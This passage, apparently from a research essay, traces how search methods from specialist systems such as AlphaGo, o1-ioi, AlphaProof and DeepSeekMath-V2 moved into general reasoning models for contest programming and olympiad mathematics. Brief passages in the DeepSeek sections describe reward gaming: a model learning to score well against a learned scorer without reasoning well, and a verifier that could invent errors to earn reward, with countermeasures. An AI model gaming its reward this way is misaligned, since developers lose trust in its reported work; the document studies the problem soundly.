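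Yu and colleagues, also at Meta, tried to remove the intermediate text. Their 2024 paper, *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, is named after the distinction in psychology between slow, deliberate thought and fast, automatic thought. They had a model use various methods that involve writing intermediate text, kept the answers that were consistent across repeated attempts, and trained the model to give those answers immediately. This worked for rephrasing a question before answering it, for removing biased or irrelevant material from a prompt, and for judging an answer by splitting the evaluation into parts. It failed for chain of thought on school mathematics problems, where the model lost the benefit of the working when it was trained to skip it.

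A likely reason is that the network performs only a fixed amount of computation for each token it generates. Rephrasing a question may take little more than recognizing its meaning, but a calculation with several steps needs somewhere to store intermediate results. This would also help to explain why a network that evaluates a chess position in one pass plays worse than an engine that can examine as many continuations as time allows. It suggests that search is more likely to move into a reasoning model's chain of thought than to disappear.

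Training on the results of search has since become common. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys tree search with language models and divides its applications into two groups. Some systems search only to answer the question at hand. Others use the reasoning that a search finds to train either the model itself or a second model that scores its reasoning. Researchers first used this kind of training to improve general reasoning, then extended it to medicine, chemistry and models that handle images.

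As in Tree of Thoughts, a move in these systems is a step of reasoning. Reasoning has no counterpart to the rules of Go, so these systems need another way to judge whether a step was good, such as a unit test, a trained scoring model or the language model itself. Wei and colleagues find tree search most effective where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and programming. In those fields, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over taking the model's most probable answer. With a less reliable check, the search may select reasoning that only looks right, and training on that reasoning would build the check's errors into the model. Their survey still lists the transfer of search into training as an open challenge.

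### Learning to search without a teacher

A model may be able to learn to search without records of anyone else's search. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that, under simplifying assumptions, a small transformer can learn to explore a tree when its only reward is for reaching the goal.

In their task, each point in the tree either has the same number of branches, k, or is a dead end, and one of the endpoints is the goal. The agent cannot see the whole tree, but it knows where it has been and whether its current location is a dead end. It can go down a branch or back up. Trying the same branch twice ends the attempt without a reward.

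The best-known way to solve such a task is depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the last point with an untried branch and takes it. Yang and colleagues first show that a transformer with two attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier in a sequence, can carry out this search. One head tracks the branches the agent has already tried, and the other detects dead ends and makes the agent turn back. They then prove that reinforcement learning produces the same mechanism from weights that all start at zero.

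The order of training matters. After training only on trees one level deep, the agent solves those almost perfectly, but its success rate on deeper trees falls roughly in proportion to 1/kˡ⁻¹, where k is the number of branches at each point and l is the number of levels. With three branches at each point, its success rate would be about 27 times lower on a tree of four levels than on a tree of one. The agent has learned to leave a dead end, but not to back up further after trying every branch at a point partway down the tree. Further training on trees of two levels teaches it to back up further, and it can then search trees much deeper than any it trained on. In simulations with three branches at each point, agents trained on one and two levels also learned to search trees of up to four levels.

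The proof covers a much simpler network than a working language model. Yang and colleagues fix most of the attention weights at zero, assume that the network represents every location as perfectly distinct, and freeze part of the network for the second stage. Depth-first search also tries branches without judging how promising they are, which would be hopeless in Go. Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to trees where some branches are more likely to contain the goal. The best policy there is to try the most likely branches first, and in simulations the agent learned to do so when quicker success earned a larger reward. But the agent learned fixed preferences between branches and did not learn how to evaluate a new position.

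Like the re-checking that emerged in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the agent's backtracking came from reward alone, not from a specialist's search.

### What the networks absorbed, and from whom

In the board games, the network that absorbed the search was also a specialist. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the program's own search and could play only Go. Jones's networks played only Hex, and the transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations played only chess. A forecaster therefore cannot use these results to estimate how long a generalist takes to follow a specialist, or to show that the generalist's and specialist's records depend on each other.

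The board-game results make the proposed mechanism credible. Training can move a large and measurable part of what a search finds into a network's weights, though the network usually remains weaker without search than with it. Whether a general model acquires any of this depends on what its developers train it on. They can apply expert iteration to mathematics or programming without teaching the model to play Go.

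## Contest programming: a hand-built pipeline passed by a general reasoning model

In a programming contest, contestants write programs to solve set problems within time and memory limits. A judging server runs the programs on hidden tests, so software can decide whether an answer is right, as it can in board games. Unlike in the board-game cases, a general model overtook a specialist here. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared its general reasoning model o3 with o1-ioi, a system its researchers had built for one contest.

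That contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which secondary-school students have ten hours to solve six problems worth 100 points each. The approach resembled that of AlphaCode, an earlier system that sampled up to a million programs per problem and used hand-written rules to choose ten.

### The o1-ioi pipeline

The researchers started from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and continued its reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. This improved its C++ and taught it the contest's submission format. The model could also run and correct its programs while reasoning.

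The rest of the system was a scaffold. Each IOI problem consists of subtasks, often the same task with different limits on the input, and a contestant keeps the best score achieved on each. The scaffold gave the model a separate version of the problem for every subtask, with the others removed, and sampled 10,000 programs. (OpenAI gives this number per subtask when describing the method, but per problem when describing the contest.)

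Contestants may make only 50 submissions per problem, so the scaffold had to select which candidate programs to submit. It first had the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. The scaffold ran the candidates on 256 valid inputs and clustered those with identical outputs. Programs in the same cluster would probably get the same verdict from the judge, so submitting several of them would be wasteful.

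The scaffold then scored each program using a learned scoring function, the program's errors on the generated inputs, and its results on the examples in the problem statement. A cluster's score was the average score of its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted. If 3,000 programs in a cluster shared the same wrong idea, a failed submission would make the scaffold more likely to try a different cluster next. The researchers set the weights by trying random values and simulating the submission process on earlier olympiads.

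The scaffold took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped working on a subtask once a program had solved it. For harder subtasks that included the same inputs, it could then discard any candidate whose outputs on those inputs differed from that program's.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The official judge was in effect choosing the best programs, so this isn't a contest result, but it shows that o1-ioi had written enough good programs for a gold medal and that the scaffold had failed to find many of them.

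OpenAI also tested its models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers on a scale similar to Elo.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the examples | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
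| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The complete o1-ioi system gained 541 points over o1. Extra training added 134 of those points, discarding programs that failed the examples added 285, and the rest of the selection strategy added 122. More than half of the gain came from a filter that requires almost no knowledge of contests.

### What o3 did instead

OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning and did not build a contest-specific selection strategy for it. Its rating is 510 points higher than o1-ioi's, so it should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time.

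The researchers later ran a newer version of o3 on the 2024 IOI problems, which came out after its training data cutoff. They gave it each problem whole, and for each one they sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most test-time compute. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal under the normal submission limit.

Some of the checking had moved into o3's chain of thought. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility, which was too slow to submit but easier to get right. It then ran both programs on small random inputs and compared the results. In one example OpenAI published, it tested strings of up to four letters and compared the two programs' answers at several positions in the output.

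o3's self-testing did part of what o1-ioi's scaffold had done, which also generated inputs and compared programs by their outputs. But the scaffold compared thousands of candidates, any of which might be wrong, while o3 compared its answer with a program it had written to be reliable. o3 also decided when the check was worth making. The programs still ran outside the network, in a code-execution tool. Self-testing was not entirely new, since o1 could already run and revise its code.

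OpenAI describes o3 as working without human-engineered strategies for contests, but it still used a scaffold to select which programs to submit. At the IOI, a simple rule picked 50 programs out of 1,024. On Codeforces, the researchers allowed ten submissions per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose them from 1,162 samples. The per-problem results show how much the scoring function could help. For eight of the problems o3 solved, ten randomly chosen samples would have included a correct program at most 20% of the time. On one of these problems, only six of the 1,162 samples were correct, and the first program submitted was one of the six.

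### Why the public record shows replacement

The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 does not isolate the effect of removing the hand-built strategy, because o3 was also a better-trained model. OpenAI did not report scores for o3 with o1-ioi's pipeline or for o1 with o3's simpler selection rule. The results show that, with enough additional training, a model could beat the old score without the old pipeline, but the pipeline might still have improved o3's score.

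The researchers also leave open whether o3 inherited anything from o1-ioi. They write that they built on "insights gained from o1 and o1-ioi", but they do not mention training o3 on o1-ioi's programs, generated tests or selection decisions. Both systems used a learned scoring function, but OpenAI does not say whether it was the same one. The researchers say that o3's self-checking emerged from reinforcement learning, as the re-checking in DeepSeek's R1-Zero did.

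In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Tossaporn Saengja, a former IOI bronze medallist, guesses that o3 would not have happened without o1-ioi's promising score under the relaxed submission limit. He thinks the 10,000 samples showed that the model's weights already contained solutions, and that reinforcement learning then made the model produce them more reliably. This mechanism is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model sometimes finds. But developers could learn that the model sometimes finds solutions by sampling from o1 itself, and Saengja offers no evidence about what OpenAI decided. Even if he is right, o1-ioi would have influenced OpenAI's research direction without supplying any training data.

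This is therefore a case of replacement, judging by the public record. But o1-ioi was a further-trained version of o1, so a forecaster who treats their results as separate signs of progress counts much of o1's ability twice, even if nothing passed from o1-ioi to o3.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts to use tree search

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, its openly released reasoning model, is a rare account of developers trying a specialist's methods on a general model and giving up. One method was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling would not scale. A model trained against a learned scorer can also learn to score well without reasoning well, and retraining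 the scorer to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still thought such scorers were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek's researchers had the model divide its answers into parts, searched over those parts with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the results. They planned to repeat this process, as in AlphaGo Zero. But text has far more possible continuations than a board position has moves. When the researchers limited how far the search could expand each node, it tended to get stuck on answers that were only locally good. They also struggled to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning. Search with a trained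 value model could improve a model's answers, but the researchers could not get the model to keep improving through repeated rounds of search and training.

DeepSeek had no equivalent of the rules of Go for judging partly written reasoning, but it succeeded by rewarding R1 mainly for correct final answers. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning models literally inherited AlphaGo's search. It is consistent with Hassabis's statement that Gemini uses techniques from AlphaGo, because he did not say which ones.

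DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove the methods could not work. Wei and colleagues survey later work in which researchers did train models on the results of tree search. That work qualifies DeepSeek's finding but does not clearly reverse it. DeepSeek's objections are strongest where the search must rely on a learned judgement of each step.

### A benchmark without tools or repeated attempts

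In June 2025, a group that included olympiad medallists challenged claims that language models had overtaken elite programmers. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. They captured the problems as the contests took place, to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions. None of the models they tested solved any of the hard problems, which are those rated above 3,000. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems and reached a rating of 2,116.

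Each model had one attempt and no way to run code. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. To investigate the difference, Zheng and colleagues gave the medium-effort version of o4-mini ten attempts, which raised its rating from 1,793 to 2,334. They conjectured that tools accounted for most of the remaining gap. More attempts did not help with the hard tier. OpenAI reported that o3, with tools, sampling and ranking, solved three of the 22 Codeforces problems rated above 3,000.

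Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with failed submissions from people of similar rating. The model made fewer mistakes in implementation and more in the underlying algorithm. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the examples in the problem statement. Discarding such programs had been the most valuable part of o1-ioi's selection strategy, but a model that cannot run code cannot test its programs to find them.

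Other results from the same month were more favourable. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) found that the best models would have won medals at some past IOIs and ICPC World Finals. However, the models may have seen solutions to these contests in training, a risk that Zheng and colleagues had tried to limit.

Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have since risen. Codesota, a third-party site that compiles scores, lists ratings of 2,176 for GPT-5, 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its *LiveCodeBench Pro* page. These ratings don't show how many hard problems each model solved. Smaller open models still solve almost no hard problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model with tools solved 45.2% of medium problems and 2.2% of hard ones from the first quarter of 2025, and no hard ones from the second quarter.

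### General models in contests, and the selection they still use

OpenAI returned to the IOI in 2025 with a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none trained specifically for the event. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), the system scored at gold-medal level and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, under the same time and submission limits. Its best model was the one OpenAI had used for that year's mathematical olympiad. The system still selected among candidate programs, using what The Decoder (2025) describes as a lightweight scaffold that replaced the previous year's more complicated one.

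At the ICPC World Finals a month later, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, compared with 11 for the best human team. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that GPT-5 and an experimental general reasoning model both proposed programs, and that the experimental model also chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the last problem took nine submissions. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the system used no bespoke test-time harness (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved.

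In July 2026, an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. One division asks for the best possible score on an open-ended task. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers chose a task intended to favour people. The other division requires exact solutions. The system solved all five problems, though two took it hours, and scored 8,300 points against the runner-up's 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness for scaling test-time compute. OpenAI has not published how many samples or how much computation the system used, so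 outsiders cannot compare these figures with o1-ioi's.

OpenAI's general models had made elaborate selection unnecessary for the company, but it remains useful with weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes GenCluster, a scaffold that clusters and ranks programs, as o1-ioi's did. The researchers tested it on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model from OpenAI. With 50 submissions allowed, increasing the number of samples per subtask from 50 to 5,000 raised the score from 332.27 to 446.75, which was enough for gold.

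Specialized training also persists. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a competition-specific version of Nemotron that NVIDIA built for the 2026 IOI. NVIDIA trained it on 22,000 selected problems and ran it inside GenCorrect, a scaffold that repeatedly generates programs, evaluates them and uses the feedback to refine them. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, it scored 535.4 points. The best human score was 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports.

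In NVIDIA's tests with a smaller model on the 2025 IOI problems, specialized training raised the score from 130 to 291, and the GenCorrect scaffold raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The scaffold added slightly more than the training did. These results show that, two years after o1-ioi, developers could still gain a great deal by training a model for contests and building a search around it. They do not show whether NVIDIA's specialist is stronger than OpenAI's general model, because the IOI and AtCoder set different problems.

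## Olympiad mathematics: from formal proof search to a general model

Software can test a contest program by running it, but it cannot reliably mark a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students write such proofs for six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions, and people mark each one out of seven points. In 2024, Google DeepMind worked around the lack of an automatic marker by building specialized systems that worked in formal languages. A year later, its general model wrote proofs in English.

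### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that software can check every step. A user builds a proof from tactics, short commands that change what remains to prove. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) treats the search for a formal proof as a one-player game. A position consists of the known facts and the remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. For each position, AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network generates tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean, using nearly the same formula as AlphaGo Zero to decide where to look next. An estimate of T remaining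 steps becomes a value of γᵀ⁻¹, where γ is a constant below 1, so the search prioritizes positions that seem close to a finished proof.

Mathematics required some changes to the search. A Go program can list every legal move, but a tactic can be almost any line of text. AlphaProof therefore samples a few tactics from the network, and samples more at positions the search keeps returning to. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can also split a goal into parts that each need a proof. AlphaProof works first on the part that looks hardest and judges the position by its longest branch. If one part seems to need three steps and the other eight, the position counts as eight steps from the end. A split into parts of five and six steps would count as only six, although both splits total eleven steps.

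AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had translated into Lean, so Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate them. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, including multiple versions of the same problem. The translator got only 60% of a test set of 50 olympiad problems right at the first attempt, but AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

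AlphaProof then improved by expert iteration, training its network on the proofs and disproofs that its search found. As in the board games, the network needed less search as it trained. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more simulations. This stage used about 80,000 days of computing on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and the translation used about 100,000 more.

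For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is working on the answer. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help, and a program makes others by systematically changing the assumptions and goals. Promising variants are used to generate more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on the variants and the original problem together, which produces a copy of the network adapted to that problem.

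Hubert and colleagues measured how much each kind of computation helped. Their olympiad test problems exclude geometry. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates in North America.

| Method and average computation per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
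| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with the largest budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

### The silver medal in 2024

Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state olympiad geometry problems, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled those. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. The language model had the same design as Gemini but was trained from scratch on synthetic geometry data. Google DeepMind reported that the system could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years. On the 2024 geometry problem, it added a point to the diagram to create the similar triangles needed for the proof, and it finished within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

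Lean experts translated the other five problems by hand. One of the two combinatorics problems was so awkward to translate that their attempts on the first day failed. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest in the contest.

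AlphaProof then trained on variants of each problem for two to three days and found proofs for both algebra problems and the number theory problem. These included Problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Including the geometry problem, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold.

The manual translation probably mattered less than it seems, at least for the three problems AlphaProof solved. Hubert and colleagues ran their automatic translator as a side experiment, and it formalized all three correctly.

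AlphaProof also depended heavily on Gemini, a general-purpose model. Versions of Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems, guessed the answers and wrote many of the variants, so the silver medal was partly due to progress in Gemini.

### What Google DeepMind added to Gemini

When the company announced the silver medal, Hassabis promised to bring the strengths of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 into the main Gemini models. The gold-medal result a year later appears to fulfil that promise. Gemini Deep Think earned its 35 points by solving five of the six problems. The olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria they used for the students' proofs, but they did not examine the system that produced them.

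According to Luong and Lockhart, the developers gave the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, in addition to parallel thinking and general hints. They also trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving.

The theorem-proving data might have come from AlphaProof, which had proved or disproved millions of statements by then, though Luong and Lockhart do not say so. AlphaProof's proofs are in Lean, so to teach a model to write proofs in English, a developer would have to translate them or train the model on both languages together. Human-written proofs are another possible source, since Luong and Lockhart thank many experts for providing data and evaluations.

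In 2024, Google DeepMind also tested a natural-language reasoning system built on Gemini on that year's olympiad problems, alongside its two specialized systems. The company said the results "showed great promise" but published no score. Luong led that work and then the 2025 effort, so Deep Think may derive more from this system than from AlphaProof.

Some expertise probably passed from the specialist projects to Deep Think. At least five of the AlphaProof paper's authors, including Lockhart, contributed to the 2025 result, as did both leaders of AlphaGeometry 2. Their experience could have shaped the reinforcement learning even if no data was transferred. This is not enough to establish absorption, because no data or method that Deep Think took from either system is identified in the public record. The company has also kept developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as separate systems.

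OpenAI's result from the same month makes it less likely that a general model needed AlphaProof's help. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model also scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, working in natural language under the contest's time limits and without tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs. Alexander Wei, who announced the result, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute rather than a method designed narrowly for the task.

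OpenAI had published research on Lean provers years earlier, but none was nearly as strong as AlphaProof. In the comparison by Hubert and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-F solved 36.6% of a set of school-competition problems, while AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version of the set with two TPU minutes per problem. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a laboratory could reach gold without a formal prover as strong as AlphaProof. But OpenAI has not published its training data or method, so outsiders cannot check the account.

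### DeepSeek's proof specialist

DeepSeek has published a clearer record of a transfer from a specialized model to another model. In late 2025 it built DeepSeekMath-V2, which specializes in natural-language proofs, and used that model's dataset and reward method to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek had trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes the specialist model, points out that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and that many theorems have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore trained a language model to mark proofs.

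DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, had one of the company's existing models write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The researchers then trained a model called the verifier to score proofs, giving it more reward the closer its score came to the expert's.

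A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the errors it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the score. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. These ratings are not an independent test, because the verifier was trained to satisfy the same meta-verifier.

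The model that writes the proofs, the generator, also has to assess its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless, so s is 0. If the generator admits this and correctly explains the errors, it earns 0.24. If it claims a perfect score, it earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. The generator therefore has a reason to find and repair errors before it finishes.

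As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to detect. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any errors it reported. They then trained the next verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, this process entirely replaced human marking. The method resembles expert iteration, with repeated checking in place of search.

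DeepSeekMath-V2 still used a large search on the hardest problems. It started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight assessments and wrote a revised proof for every pair, or 512 in all. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

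### What Speciale inherited

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that DeepSeek added DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and reward method to Speciale's training to improve its mathematical proofs. Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, with full marks on the first five and none on the sixth. DeepSeekMath-V2 had solved the same five. Unlike Google DeepMind, DeepSeek named both the specialized model and what it reused from that model, so this is a documented case of absorption in training.

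Speciale was trained with the specialist's data and rewards, but it still used search to attempt the olympiad problems. Inside a scaffold built for proofs, it repeatedly generated, checked and revised a proof until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit on revisions. DeepSeek describes this loop as identical to the specialist's.

Speciale was narrower than a typical general model. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and relaxed the penalty for long answers. The standard DeepSeek-V3.2 also learned from data on agents and human preferences, much of it produced by specialist models. DeepSeek reports the mathematics olympiad score for Speciale, not for the standard model. Speciale was still much broader than a proof-writing system. With no training aimed at either contest, it scored 492 out of 600 on the 2025 programming olympiad and solved 10 of 12 problems from the ICPC World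 Finals.

It is unclear how many of Speciale's 35 points were due to DeepSeekMath-V2, because DeepSeek did not publish a score for the same model trained without that system's data, or for the model without the revision loop. The olympiad problems had also been public for months when DeepSeek reported the result, so the test was less secure than Google DeepMind's attempt under contest conditions.

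Deep Think and OpenAI's model both scored 35 points before DeepSeekMath-V2 did, whereas in the usual account the specialist comes first. Shao and colleagues cite Deep Think's result as showing that language models could verify complex proofs, so a general model's success encouraged work on the specialist. They also built DeepSeekMath-V2 on a base version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Ability and ideas were moving both ways between general and specialized models, and we can't infer much from the short lag within DeepSeek about how long a general model usually takes to catch up.

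### Formal provers after AlphaProof

Formal provers continued to improve after general models won gold. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. It combines a specially trained proof-search model with Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning, so AlphaProof's general approach is still used outside Google DeepMind. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open prover whose search follows AlphaProof's even more closely.

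Other developers have moved the search into the model or dropped the specialized model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that several open provers, including Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, sometimes replace explicit search with the model's own reasoning. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned during training to call its tools. Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with added tools for using Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) says these tools include ones that search for existing theorems and assist with informal reasoning.

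Numina-Lean-Agent's perfect Putnam score suggests that a general agent can now do much of what once required a network trained on Lean proofs. The score does not show that the agent inherited anything from AlphaProof or that it could succeed without the formal tools, which are part of a scaffold built for mathematics.

### Agents for research mathematics

Developers have also built new scaffolds around the general models that replaced the olympiad specialists. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes one of them, Google's Aletheia, which runs on Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia generates, checks and corrects solutions, and can search the web. Gemini Deep Think can now solve olympiad problems without AlphaProof, but a specialized procedure may still help it with research.

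Google's AI co-mathematician is another agent system for research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that it scored 48% on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics problem set maintained by the research organization Epoch AI. A few months later, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

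The gap of nearly 50 points is larger than a fair comparison would show. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50 at launch. A system that finds the right answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. The two systems also use different underlying models, and their scores do not show how much the co-mathematician's scaffold contributed. Even so, a general model came close to a perfect score within months of a specialized agent system solving about half the problems. This counts as replacement because there is no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on anything from Google's system.

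Benchmarks with known answers also don't test much of what mathematicians do. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that Deep Think helped resolve open conjectures and improve known mathematical bounds, and calls such models "genuine, expert-level collaborators". That judgment comes from people who worked with the model and is based on selected cases. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a more modest example, a proof of Crouzeix's conjecture by Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger. They credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting a key lead, but said they had developed, verified and written the final proof themselves.

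### Lean as a checker for general models

Lean can check a model's proof when people cannot easily do so. In one project, Deep Think wrote a proof of a result in mathematical physics about the equilibrium of a plasma, and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. A mathematician guided the work over ten days, and Lean's kernel guaranteed that the formal proof was correct, which neither model could do. According to *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Deep Think's first proof served as the plan for the whole formalization, but its later advice mattered less because Claude could often make the smaller decisions itself.

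AlphaProof searched for a proof directly in Lean, whereas in this project the general model found the argument first and Lean checked it later. *OpenProver* (2026) describes a system that automates the same sequence. After finding a proof in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and uses any error messages to revise the Lean version. If the translation exposes a flaw, the system returns to the original proof. Formalizing a proof is often harder than finding it, though this may change as Lean's library grows.

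The kernel can check a proof only against the formal statement it receives. If a model defines a concept incorrectly, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This risk was small at the 2024 olympiad, where experts wrote the formal statements, but it is greater in research, where the model may have to define concepts that Mathlib does not contain. *Turing Agent* describes a system called Theo that tests proposed definitions by trying to prove simpler results that should follow from them. Such tests can reveal a bad definition, but someone still has to judge whether the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant.

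## Evolutionary program search: training the model on what the search finds

AlphaProof can adapt to a hard problem by training its network on variants of that problem. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better algorithms, does not train its model. Its only record of what works on a problem is a growing collection of programs outside the model. Several research groups have since tried to train the model on what the search finds. Their experiments are directly relevant to absorption because they compare a search that trains its model with one that leaves the model unchanged.

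### The AlphaEvolve loop

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The scaffold picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
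2. A Gemini model proposes an edit, by writing out a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with.
3. The scaffold applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

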